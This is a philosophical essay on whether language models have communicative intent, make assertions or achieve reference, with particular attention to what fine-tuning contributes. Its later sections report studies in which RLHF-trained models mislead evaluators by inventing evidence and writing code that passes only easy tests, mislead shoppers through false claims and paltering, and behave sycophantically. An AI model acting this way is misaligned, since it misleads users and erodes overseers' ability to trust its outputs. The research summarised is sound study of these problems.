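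They also cite experiments with economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had previously been the second player. This could mean that it took the other player's position into account, although changing the prompt can also change a model's answers for less interesting reasons.

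Against this, Goldstein and Levinstein note that a user sets an agent's goals and that each session starts without memories of earlier ones. They also accept Millière's more recent argument that RLHF produces shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt and do not amount to real deliberation about norms. They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat, because a slight change in wording can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see its behaviour as the pursuit of a unified goal.

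One of their replies is that each session might contain a separate agent. An agent playing chess in Tuesday's session would want to win and have no interest in the poem written in Monday's. This reply doesn't require fine-tuning. It also fits Grice's analysis quite well, since an intention to tell someone something need not outlast the conversation, and even a person with severe amnesia can mean what she says.

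The other reply is that the model may have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and may not believe everything it writes. This reply depends heavily on fine-tuning, because pretraining gives a model no reason to please anyone. But if the model may not believe what it writes, any inconsistency can count as a lie, which makes the claim difficult to test from behaviour alone.

Goldstein and Levinstein expect more progress from representationalism, the view that a belief is an internal state that represents something and has the right role in producing behaviour. Researchers can inspect a model's internal states far more thoroughly than a person's. To show communicative intent, they would have to find a state that represents what the reader will come to believe, and show that the model's choice of words depends on it. The politeness experiments by Murthy and colleagues, which fitted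 a formula to models' answers, do not show this.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence is suggestive but leaves the question open. They also distinguish this question from whether the outputs mean anything. Someone who reads French sentences aloud phonetically, without knowing French, has beliefs and desires, but that doesn't settle whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them.

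### Borrowing the designers' intentions

The intentions behind a text might also belong to the people who built the system. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives the example of a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. When their bank's computer sends a message for "Samuel", the name refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. The customer's entry on a form and the bank's general purposes are enough to determine which one. What a thermostat displays is likewise true when the device works as its designers intended. The paper argues that ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers.

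The argument does not mention fine-tuning as a condition, but it is much more convincing for an assistant than for a base model. A base model that continues a question with a false answer from an imaginary forum has predicted text, as its designers trained it to do. Developers try to make the model answer truthfully during fine-tuning. OpenAI's instructions to its raters, which asked for truthful responses, are direct evidence of this intention.

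Borrowed intentions might be enough to reject the first premise of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument, since the required intentions would exist without belonging to the model. But this approach has trouble with ambiguity. The form at the bank determines which Samuel a message is for, but OpenAI's general wish for true answers does not determine whether the sentence means that the company or its former chief executive was in a strong position, because both readings could be true. Even where borrowed intentions settle what a sentence means, they make the assistant more like the station announcement than like the guest who shouts "Fire!"

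### Assertion, norms and sanctions

Some philosophers explain meaning through the rules of a social practice instead of the speaker's state of mind. In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Gubelmann (2024) holds that linguistic meaning consists in conventional norms for using expressions correctly, and that the basic unit of meaning is the speech act, such as an assertion or a request. On this view, words do not need a prior connection to objects to have meaning, so the grounding problem that Bender and Koller raise does not arise. In workshop slides, Gubelmann adds that language models can learn the regularities that result when people follow these norms. He denies that learning them amounts to understanding on the philosopher Robert Brandom's theory, which treats an assertion as a commitment that the speaker must be ready to defend with reasons.

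Gubelmann's argument against the grounding problem covers base models as well as assistants. But his account gives RLHF a distinct role, because a rater applies the norms to the model's own answer.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have descriptive functions, meaning that their function is to describe how things are, and only if the agents it interacts with can sanction it. Base models fail the first requirement. Fine-tuning for "groundedness" or "correctness" may enable models to meet it, but these models still fail the second. Butlin and Viebahn consider sanctions necessary because assertion is a practice governed by norms. A person who asserts something false may lose credibility or face a complaint.

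Reward is an obvious candidate for the missing sanction, since training makes low-scoring answers less likely, but it usually comes from raters during development, not from the users who later rely on the answers. A user who catches a mistake can correct the assistant or report the answer, and the report may affect some future model. Neither response obviously penalizes the assistant in that conversation, and if the user stops trusting it, the company loses a customer.

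The rewarded parrot shows why low reward alone should not count as a sanction. Its calls arguably have a descriptive function, because the owner gave it nuts for calling when there was a fire, and the owner withholds nuts after false alarms. If withholding nuts were a sanction, the parrot would meet both requirements and could make assertions, which few people would accept. The blogger rodney, in *The Space of Reasons*, uses a similar parrot, trained to say "it's raining" when it rains, as a clear example of something that asserts nothing. If such parrots are to be excluded, a sanction has to hold the speaker to a norm, and the speaker probably has to be able to treat the sanction as a response to breaking that norm.

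An assistant comes closer than a parrot to having a communicative intent of its own, because it can give reasons for an answer, qualify it or withdraw it when a user challenges it. Training on conversations makes it much better at this. But if it would withdraw a true answer as readily as a false one, its withdrawals are poor evidence that it was committed to the answer.

People can also use a system to make assertions on their own behalf. If a company publishes a chatbot's answer as its own, customers can hold the company to it, whatever training the chatbot had. Butlin and Viebahn discuss such proxy assertions, which belong to the company and do not make the chatbot an asserter. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) find serious considerations for and against the claim that chatbots themselves assert, and propose calling them "proto-assertors", a category that allows for systems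 that meet only some of the conditions for assertion. An assistant trained for accuracy would have a stronger claim to this label than a base model, even if neither intends to tell anyone anything.

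## Functions that depend on how the world is

Something can be wrong about the world without intending to communicate. A fuel gauge that shows half a tank when the tank is empty is wrong because people built it to show the fuel level. Some philosophers think that states inside an animal can also be right or wrong, and that a history of selection or learning sets the standard without a designer. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, extends this idea to language models and contains the most developed argument that fine-tuning supplies something that linguistic form lacks.

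Coelho Mollo and Millière posted the first version of "The Vector Grounding Problem" in April 2023, revised it in 2025 and published it in February 2026. They claim that some of a language model's internal states, and the outputs those states help to produce, are about things outside language, regardless of how a reader interprets them. They do not claim that language models understand anything or perform speech acts. They call the connection to things outside language referential grounding. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris both have it. Harnad had asked how the symbols in a computer program could have it. The paper's title refers instead to vectors, the lists of numbers that language models compute with.

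Researchers also use "grounding" for several other connections. A model might link the word "dog" to a picture of a dog, to other words such as "pet", to an entry in a database, or to what a conversation partner means by it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that none of these links is enough by itself to make the word about dogs, because each connects one representation to another. Linking the word to a picture, for example, helps only if something makes the picture about dogs.

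### Information, selection and error

The argument relies on teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state's content depends on what selection or training shaped the state to do. Their standard example is a neuron in V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The neuron fires when there is an edge at a certain place in view.

The neuron carries information about edges, in the sense that its firing makes an edge more probable:

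P(edge | neuron fires) > P(edge)

If an edge is at that place half the time, and the neuron fires in 90% of those cases and 10% of the others, then its firing raises the probability of an edge from 50% to 90%.

Information is too common to explain what a state is about. Smoke carries information about fire and tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but neither is a representation unless something uses it as one. Information also can't explain how a state could be mistaken. One in ten of the neuron's firings happens without an edge, but the statistics don't show that these firings are errors. One could equally say that the neuron signals "an edge or anything else that makes it fire", in which case it is never wrong.

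Natural selection supplies the missing standard for when a neuron's firing is wrong. Animals whose neurons fired at edges could pick out objects better and left more descendants, so such neurons exist today partly because they signalled edges. Signalling edges is therefore their function, just as a heart's function is to pump blood. A heart also makes a thumping noise, but hearts do not exist because of the noise, and a silent heart that pumped well would not be defective. A neuron that fires when there is no edge fails to do what selection favoured it for, and so misrepresents the scene.

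A state can have such a function and still be wrong most of the time. When a prey animal flees from every shadow, its alarm state represents a predator even though there usually isn't one. False alarms do the animal little harm compared with missing one predator.

Many of these theories also accept learning as a source of functions. If feedback strengthens a response during an animal's life because the response carried useful information, the response acquires a function without any change in the genes. The theory can then apply to a network that developers train. For a state R and a condition C in the world, the requirements are roughly:

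- R carries information about C.
- R exists, or persists, because carrying this information helped the system succeed.

If R then occurs without C, it misrepresents.

### From human text to a standard outside language

With these requirements, the argument about language models goes as follows:

1. A state that meets both requirements is about the condition it carries information on.
2. Some states of a language model carry information about the world, because the people who wrote its training text were in contact with the world.
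3. In pretraining, success means predicting the next token, which is a standard internal to language.
4. In fine-tuning for factual accuracy, success means giving true answers, which depends on how things are outside language.
5. Therefore fine-tuning for accuracy can give some states the function of carrying information about the world, and these states can misrepresent it.

The information reaches the model indirectly, but people also learn much of what they know indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because what they have heard goes back, through teachers and books, to people who handled it. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a language model as one more link in such a chain. They also point out that word order often reflects order in the world, as when Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici" lists events in the order they happened.

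They cite evidence that models pick up some of this structure. Liétard and colleagues (2021) found that language models' representations of cities predicted the cities' coordinates better than chance. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 some colour names with their numerical codes, and it could then often work out the codes for names not in the examples.

A matching structure alone does not establish what a state is about. A row of internal states numbered from 1 to 100 matches a range of temperatures, but it matches the house numbers on a long street equally well, so the argument also requires a history of selection.

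The octopus in Bender and Koller's story meets the information requirement too. If B reports the weather every morning, the octopus's record of the messages carries information about rain on an island it will never visit. On this theory, the decisive question is whether anything selected the octopus's states for carrying that information, not whether the octopus has direct contact with the island.

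In pretraining, the model's immediate task is to predict a token. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this its *proximate* function, and they call what it achieves by predicting tokens an *ultimate* function. An ultimate function can involve the world, as accurate description does, but something must give the model that function. Suppose someone wrote in a forum post in the training data that water boils at 100 °C on the summit of Everest. Pretraining then makes "100" more probable in that context because the author wrote it, regardless of the true boiling point.

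Fine-tuning for accuracy can work differently. When a rater checks a table of boiling points, the correction does depend on the true value. (Whether raters usually reward truth, or only what convinces them, is a separate question.)

A small calculation shows how such feedback could select a state. Let h be an internal state that equals 1 when a question concerns a high place and 0 otherwise. Let the log-odds of "about 70 °C" against "100 °C" be wh + b, where the weight w sets how strongly h affects the answer. If p is the probability of "about 70 °C" and Δr is its reward minus that of "100 °C", the average reward changes with w at the rate

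Δr · p(1 − p) · h

With Δr = 2 and p = 0.4, as before, the rate is 0.48 when h is 1, so training increases w. If the table had favoured 100 °C, Δr would have been negative and training would have reduced w. A question about a beach has h = 0, so it does not change w. Training therefore strengthens the state's influence because the state carries information about altitude and altitude affects how water boils.

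Real states are rarely this simple, and one question doesn't settle what h is about. The summit of Everest is cold as well as high, so a state that was active for cold places would have received the same boost. Comparisons involving warm plateaus and cold coasts would favour the altitude state over the temperature state. A state might also track something people have no word for. In a 2026 post on the philosophy site Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models' states may have partly or wholly "alien" contents, because their training and their conditions for success differ so much from ours.

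### Whole models and their parts

The 2023 preprint mostly assigns functions to the model as a whole. Through feedback, the model acquires the ultimate function of producing factually correct statements, and it misrepresents when it produces a false one. But the parts of a thing don't automatically share its function, just as the strap of a wristwatch doesn't have the function of showing the time.

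In the later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière put the argument in terms of internal states. They write that states that help the model produce true answers persist through fine-tuning because the information they carry matters to success. This version fits teleosemantics better, since its usual examples are particular states such as the firing of a neuron, but it also requires more evidence. Someone would have to find a state that carries the information, show that the model's answers depend on it, and show that fine-tuning kept or strengthened it for that reason. The 2023 preprint does not identify a state in an assistant for which anyone has done all of this.

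Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, asked how a language model differs from a PID controller, the simple feedback device that holds an oven at a set temperature. Engineers tune the controller, too, so that its internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that the controller has a state about temperature, because their standard is deliberately low. They note that neurons that represent edges do not understand edges, and they suggest that the same is true of the states of language models. This makes their conclusion easier to believe but a weaker answer to Bender and Koller, because a model could have a state about altitude and still be unable to retrieve what a speaker wants to know about Everest. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that the problem remains unsolved and rejects the representational framework altogether.

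### The sensorigraph

The 2023 preprint uses a thought experiment to respond to the common view that a text-only model lacks reference because it has never seen or touched anything. Millions of people receive a brain implant at birth, called a sensorigraph, that records everything they see, hear and feel, and every movement they make. Developers cut these recordings into short clips and train a network, the S-model, to predict the next clip from the earlier ones. Eventually the S-model can continue any recording so well that nobody can distinguish the result from a real person's experience.

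The S-model connects the word "coconut" to the look of a coconut, its weight in the hand and the movements needed to open it. No existing system links words to sensation this richly. But like the octopus, the S-model has never encountered a coconut. It was still trained to predict the next item in a sequence, using records of other people's encounters. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that sensory data give a model much more information about the world than text does, but that the difference is one of degree.

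Readers may well feel that the S-model's states are about coconuts. If they are right, a passive learner with no contact of its own can achieve reference, contrary to the usual objection to text-only models. A critic would then need to explain why recordings of sights and sounds are good enough and written records of speech are not. The critic could answer that sights and sounds resemble their causes more closely, but resemblance has the same weakness as the row of numbered states, which matched too many things at once.

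The thought experiment gives less support to the requirement of selection. Someone who doubts that a state's history matters can accept everything about the S-model and still conclude that rich enough information is sufficient. The 2025 revision omits the sensorigraph, and the argument about fine-tuning does not depend on it.

### Pictures and robots

Coelho Mollo and Millière also claim that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. If fine-tuning on text for accuracy is enough, images and bodies cannot be necessary, so that part of the claim depends on the main argument. To argue that images and bodies are not sufficient, they discuss two real systems.

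CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, learns to match pictures with their captions. Training moves the vector for a picture closer to the vector for its caption and away from the vectors for other captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière see no obvious way for CLIP to acquire a function that involves the world, although many researchers would call such a model grounded by definition. Their reason is that CLIP succeeds when it picks the caption that came with the picture. For example, if someone posted a photograph of a wolf with the caption "my dog", training would reward CLIP for matching the two.

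SayCan, a 2022 project, combined a language model with a robot. Given a request such as "bring me an apple", the language model broke the task into steps (find an apple, pick it up), and other software moved the robot. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot came back with an apple, so the robot's successes and failures could not select any of the model's states. The steps are also goals rather than descriptions, so if the world doesn't match a step, the step is unfulfilled, not wrong.

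The SayCan example is persuasive within the theory because the robot's actions did not affect the model's training. It does not cover systems that learn from the results of their own actions, which Coelho Mollo and Millière consider better candidates.

### What prediction can select

The first version of the paper already allowed that some models might acquire functions involving the world without RLHF. It focused mostly on prompts. If a prompt lists several colour names with their correct codes and then another name, the model's task is arguably to give the right code for that colour, and this function would last only as long as the exchange. Coelho Mollo and Millière cited research suggesting that learning from a prompt is equivalent to a kind of temporary training. Prompting seems a weak source of functions, because nobody scores the model's attempts, so nothing favours the states that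 led to a correct code. The pair's blog post does not mention this possible source.

The post does keep the more interesting case of board games. Researchers trained the network Othello-GPT only on written lists of moves from the game Othello, with no pictures of the board and no rules. But it developed internal states that track which squares hold which pieces, and research on such models indicates that these states affect the moves they predict. Whether a move is legal depends on the position, so tracking the board is an efficient way to predict the next token. The states then persist because they carry information about the board. A proximate function internal to language could thus give rise to an ultimate function that concerns the game.

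Games suit this argument because the text always matches the facts. Every list contains only legal moves, whereas forum posts about Everest contain mistakes. But the moves in an Othello game also fix the position completely, so any information about the board is also information about the text so far. It is therefore hard to say that training selected the model's internal states for carrying information about the board rather than about the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that pieces and positions belong to the world of the game and are not parts of language. That may be right, though a program could write such lists without any physical board. The example gives limited help with ordinary words, because a board position may be purely abstract in a way that the boiling point of water cannot be.

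The case for pretraining has nonetheless become more prominent. The 2023 abstract of *The Vector Grounding Problem* claimed referential grounding for certain models, "particularly those fine-tuned" with RLHF. The published abstract describes language models as trained on text alone, does not mention fine-tuning, and claims that they can meet both requirements. The post still presents fine-tuning as the "most straightforward" route and pretraining as a tentative one that may work best in formally constrained domains. But it also suggests that, in certain domains, prediction may select for states that track the structure behind the data.

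If that idea extends beyond games, it weakens the contrast between pretraining and fine-tuning. People who write about boiling points usually get them right, so a state that tracks the real values will usually help a model predict what they write. One could say that pretraining selected that state for carrying information about how water boils. CLIP would also be harder to exclude, because a state that tracks dogs helps match captions with pictures of dogs, even if some captions are wrong.

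Pretraining and fine-tuning would still have different effects where writers are often mistaken. If most posts give the boiling point on Everest as 100 °C, pretraining favours a state that tracks the common mistake, while accurate feedback favours one that tracks the truth. On this view, fine-tuning matters most for questions that people often get wrong in writing.

### The objection that fine-tuning only elicits

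A natural objection is that fine-tuning happens too late to give a state its function. Pretraining produced the states that carry information about altitude and boiling points, and fine-tuning only gets the model to use them. If a state's function comes from the process that produced it, the function of these states is still to predict text. The 2025 revision of the paper discusses a related objection from the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, that fine-tuning is a marginal procedure.

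A fair amount of evidence suggests that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model learned in pretraining. *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?* (2023) reports that, in small artificial tasks, fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities. *Fine-Tuned Network Relies on Generic Representation to Solve Unseen Cognitive Task* (2024) reports that GPT-2, when fine-tuned on a decision task adapted from neuroscience, depended heavily on representations from pretraining, especially in its later layers. A version that learned the task from scratch developed mechanisms more specific to it. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned a series of checkpoints from the same pretraining run and found, across 18 datasets, that longer pretraining could improve a model in ways that appeared only after fine-tuning. Kwon's probes, which found senders' intents in base models as well as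 tuned ones, fit the same pattern.

Other results show that fine-tuning does change a model's internal states. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject biased a model's activations so strongly that simple tools could reveal the subject. However, a bias towards a subject is different from a state that tracks facts about it. A model might be primed to discuss mountains without representing their heights any better.

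How far fine-tuning reuses old features may depend on the network. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) derived exact formulas for diagonal linear networks, a very simple class, and found four regimes of fine-tuning. Which regime a network fell into depended on its initial parameters. These networks are far simpler than an assistant, but the result is a reason not to assume, as a general law, that fine-tuning only elicits what a network already has.

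*TuCo* (2025) offers a way to measure the contribution of fine-tuning in a full-sized model. For any input h to a layer, the output of the fine-tuned layer splits into two parts:

f_tuned(h) = f_pre(h) + [f_tuned(h) − f_pre(h)]

The first part is what the pretrained layer would have produced, and the part in brackets is what fine-tuning added. *TuCo* proves that the relative size of the two parts limits how far the final internal states of the tuned and pretrained models can differ. A small addition may still be enough to change the model's answer.

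The objection would be mistaken even if fine-tuning created no new states, because selection can give an existing trait a new function. In evolution, mutations create new traits, and natural selection determines which of them spread. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew. When flight became useful, selection preserved and reshaped feathers because they helped with flying, which gave them a new function. In the same way, pretraining could produce an altitude state because it helps to predict text, and fine-tuning could preserve or strengthen that state because it helps to produce true answers.

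This reply works only if fine-tuning favours the state for that reason, and survival alone is poor evidence of such selection. A useless state can survive a short fine-tuning run because nothing disturbed it, whereas a useless trait tends to decay over many generations. The KL penalty even discourages changes to the model's answers, whether or not those answers are true. The altitude state would probably survive fine-tuning on love poems, but nobody would conclude that this had given it a new function.

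In the calculation with h and w, fine-tuning increased the influence of the state h on the answer because h carried information about altitude. It left h itself unchanged, as someone who thinks that fine-tuning only elicits what a model already has would expect. Researchers could look for better evidence of this kind of selection by fine-tuning one copy of a model with an accurate table of boiling points and another with a table that gives 100 °C for every altitude. If the altitude state gained influence only in the first copy, that would be good evidence that feedback had selected its use.

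Another copy of the model could learn from a table in which every temperature is ten degrees too low. To match the table, it would still need to track altitude, so training would strengthen the altitude state even though the rewarded answers were false. A state can therefore acquire the function of carrying information about altitude without any reward for truth, as long as the reward depends systematically on altitude. The 2023 preprint ties the argument closely to raters who care about honesty, which seems stricter than the theory requires for internal states. But the kind of reward clearly matters for the function of producing *true* answers.

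Because functions depend on history, inspecting the finished model could not settle whether it has them. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact copy of him by chance, and many teleosemantic theories imply that the copy's thoughts would at first be about nothing. The 2025 revision discusses a similar "Swamp LLM", a model with exactly the same weights as an assistant but produced by a random process. It would give the same answers as the assistant, but its states would have no history of selection and so no function. Some people regard this as a reason to reject the theory. For those who accept the theory, the record of how developers trained a model is part of the evidence about what its states represent.

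It is also unclear how much of a model's knowledge this argument covers. An edge-detecting neuron can represent the edge of a laptop, although no ancestral animal saw one, because selection favoured it for responding to edges in general. Similarly, if fine-tuning selects a general mechanism, such as one that ranks well-supported claims above popular ones, its function could extend to subjects that no rater checked. But a state that encodes only the height of one mountain would need its own history of selection to have a function. Many such states may have played no part in any answer that received feedback, so the case for their having functions still depends on what pretraining selected.

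## Whether feedback selects for truth or for approval

*The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that fine-tuning gives a model's states functions that depend on the world, using a toy case in which judges rank responses solely by how much truth and how little falsehood they contain. Real raters, however, choose the response they think is better, and a false answer can easily seem better than a true one. Feedback might then select a model's states for tracking what raters approve of, whether or not it is true.

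### The frog and the fly

Theories that derive a state's content from its function face a similar problem, the indeterminacy problem, which philosophers were debating long before language models existed. A frog snaps at flies, but also at almost any small dark thing that moves, including a pellet that an experimenter rolls past it. Some state in the frog's visual system triggers the snap, and natural selection preserved that state because it helped frogs to feed. We could call the state a detector of flies, of food, or of small dark moving things. In a pond these are mostly the same objects, so the history of selection fits all three descriptions. The descriptions differ, however, on what counts as an error. If the state represents flies, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, but if it represents small dark moving things, the frog has correctly detected one, even though it can't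 eat it.

Defenders of such theories disagree about what the frog's state represents. Ruth Millikan says it represents food, because that is what the rest of the frog needs from the state. Karen Neander says it represents anything small, dark and moving, because that is what the frog's visual system can respond to. *The Vector Grounding Problem* mentions the issue only in a note, which calls such worries misguided if theories of content are treated as scientific explanations. That may be fair for frogs, since biologists can explain the snap without choosing between these descriptions. It is less satisfying for assistants, because true answers and approved answers sometimes differ during the training itself.

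The assistant's training also lacks a check that the frog faces. A frog that lived among pellets and could not tell them from flies would starve, because pellets would not feed it. But a rater who believes a convincing falsehood gives it the same reward as a true answer.

Even if RLHF rewards only approval, the assistant's states could be about other things. Natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction, but an edge-detecting neuron represents edges, because signalling edges is how it helped animals survive and reproduce. Approval could play the same part in RLHF. If a state that carries information about altitude earns approval by making answers about boiling points correct, its content can still be altitude. The question is therefore what a state has to track to earn approval, which depends on how raters judge answers.

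### A rater who does not check

Suppose the rater in the Everest example does not look anything up and prefers "100 °C" because people remember that figure from school. The rewards are now 2 for "100 °C" and 0 for "about 70 °C". With β at 1, the weights are 0.6 · e² ≈ 4.43 and 0.4, so the probability of the wrong answer rises from 0.6 to 0.92. Training also weakens the influence of the model's altitude state, because using it now lowers the reward, while using a state that tracks what people commonly believe about boiling water raises it.

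A reward model learns from many raters, some of whom check the answers. Suppose raters who check choose the correct answer, "about 70 °C", 88% of the time, and the others choose it 12% of the time. If 30% of raters check, the correct answer wins about 35% of the comparisons, so its reward is 0.63 lower than the wrong answer's. The wrong answer's probability still rises, to 0.74. In this example, the correct answer gains only if more than half of the raters check.

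Raters who don't check slow learning down, but they reverse it only if they share a misconception. If 90% of raters choose at random and only 10% check, the correct answer still wins 54% of the comparisons, and its probability rises from 0.40 to 0.44.

Users can also supply the misconception. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse prompts in which the user has a false belief and the model can either agree or correct it. Let p be the probability that the base model agrees. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing responses and m₀ the same average over its corrections. Training to the optimum then changes the probability of agreement by

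p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

If the user has suggested 100 °C, with the numbers above, this comes to 0.24 · 6.39 / 4.83, or about 0.32, which is the rise from 0.6 to 0.92.

Because the formula averages exponentials, a few very high scores can raise the result sharply. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses score 0 and the tenth scores 4. Corrections have the higher average score, 1 against 0.4, but m₁ is about 6.4 and m₀ only 2.7, so agreement still increases. Raters who usually reward corrections could therefore still produce a more agreeable model if a few agreeing responses score high enough.

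Shapira and colleagues also point out that p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base model is confident, which they say effectively eliminates the effect. That is true only when optimization pressure is mild. With the rewards above and β set to 1, a base model that agrees 1% of the time would agree 7% of the time after training. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the same reward gap would make the model agree almost every time if training reached the optimum, for any realistic level of confidence in the base model. In their experiments, rewards that favoured one kind of response were common, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

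### When raters try to be accurate

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often raters miss errors. They chose two tasks with known correct answers so that they could compare what people approved with what was right.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained this 7-billion-parameter model with two reward models. One was trained on the judgements of people who assessed such arguments without a time limit and were told to do their best. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. In the second task, a model wrote programs. There weren't enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, but a pilot study had found that people usually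 check a program with two or three simple tests. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

People then judged the results without knowing which came from the trained models. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers, who had the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct judgments.

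Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely increased. The table shows the change in approval, the share of all verdicts that were wrong, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. The last figure covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Source of the reward | Approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
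| Reading: raters with no time limit | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena users | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators did worse than chance at judging outputs from models trained with the first reward model. On the programs, at least, this wasn't for lack of effort, since they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF than before it. The reading model now invented more plausible evidence and defended one answer throughout, whereas it had previously started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the sort of test a person would think of. In one case, evaluators spotted the fault in the earlier model's program, which passed 58% of the full set of tests,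 but accepted the later model's program, which passed 27%.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness, meaning the right answer or a program that passed every test. Correctness improved, but approval rose only a little or fell, and evaluators accepted wrong outputs much less often than after ordinary RLHF. On the reading task, many evaluators said they were unsure, because this training had not made the explanations persuasive.

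The comparison is good evidence that the source of the reward determines what training selects. The same starting models and algorithm produced better answers with one reward and more convincing answers with the other. But the models were small, three minutes is short for a passage of that length, and the programming reward only imitated human judgement. Correctness did not fall sharply under ordinary RLHF, so training had not weakened whatever the models used to find answers, but had mostly strengthened their ability to argue for them.

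### Indifference to truth

A liar still has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid telling it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech that is produced without caring whether it is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned this idea into a measurement. Let p be the probability that a model gives to a statement when someone asks it directly, and let y be 1 if the model asserts the statement to a user and 0 if it denies it. With r for the correlation between p and y, their index is

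BI = 1 − |r|

An honest speaker has a correlation near 1 and a consistent liar has one near −1, so both have an index near 0. A salesman who tells customers whatever will please them has a correlation near 0 and an index near 1.

Their main experiment put a model in the position of such a salesman. A shopper wants a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, and the model knows whether the cheapest product has it, knows that it does not, or has no information. Liang and colleagues compared Llama models before and after RLHF for the shopper's immediate satisfaction. These are the rates at which Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature:

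| What the model knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285, and more than 80% of the trained model's responses received the top satisfaction rating. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. "Belief" here means only the model's answer to a direct multiple-choice question, so the result could also be described as the model giving different answers to different questions. On either description, the model still contained the information, but training had made its sales talk depend on it less.

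The trained model still claimed the feature less often when it had information that the product lacked it than when it had no information, so the state that carried this information still had some influence. Paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, became more common, and its harm to shoppers nearly doubled. A model can palter only if it distinguishes true statements from false ones at least some of the time, so even this form of deception requires states that track facts.

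The training in this experiment rewarded the shopper's satisfaction before the shopper could use the product. It shows what happens when approval is the only standard, a harsher setup than most developers intend. On a broader set of scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, the same forms of misleading talk increased by only about 8% to 10%.

### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Many researchers attribute it to preference training, because raters like agreement. The best recent measurements only partly support this explanation. If it is right, sycophancy in released assistants is evidence that feedback selects for approval.

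In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. One benchmark measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues against it. Another measures how often the model sides with the user's stated opinion, and a third scores advice for flattery, such as validating the user or accepting a doubtful premise. Each cell below lists the percentages for the base model, the model after instruction tuning, and the model after preference training.

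| | SmolLM3 3B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 66 / 53 / 48 | 78 / 61 / 64 | 59 / 51 / 45 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71 / 92 / 92 | 72 / 80 / 82 | 72 / 85 / 92 |
| Flatters when giving advice | 41 / 77 / 74 | 53 / 84 / 88 | 48 / 75 / 74 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four involve Olmo 3. Instruction tuning had much larger effects. It increased flattery and agreement with opinions in all three models but made them better at holding on to correct answers. Yang and colleagues looked for an internal direction associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. For every model, the four datasets that activated it most were collections of demonstrations. Yang and colleagues consider this suggestive but not proof of a cause.

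A model can therefore learn to please by imitating pleasing responses, without any rater's approval. However, Olmo 3's preference pairs came from models, so the study doesn't directly test the effect of human raters' choices.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that the usual measurements confuse how much weight a model gives a user's suggestion with how strongly it already preferred its own answer. A model changes its answer when the suggestion outweighs that preference. Suppose two models both prefer "about 70 °C" to "100 °C", one with log-odds of 0.5 and the other with 1.6. If a user's "I think it's 100 °C" lowers both log-odds by 1, the first model changes its answer and the second does not, although both gave the suggestion the same weight. Fine-tuning usually makes models more confident, so it can make them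 look more independent than they are.

Yao and colleagues measured the lead and the effect of the suggestion separately in 13 versions of open models, using multiple-choice questions. Every base model already gave some weight to a claim in the prompt. It gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from someone who is usually wrong, so it had learned something about whom to trust from prediction alone. This deference can make answers more accurate, because professors are right more often.

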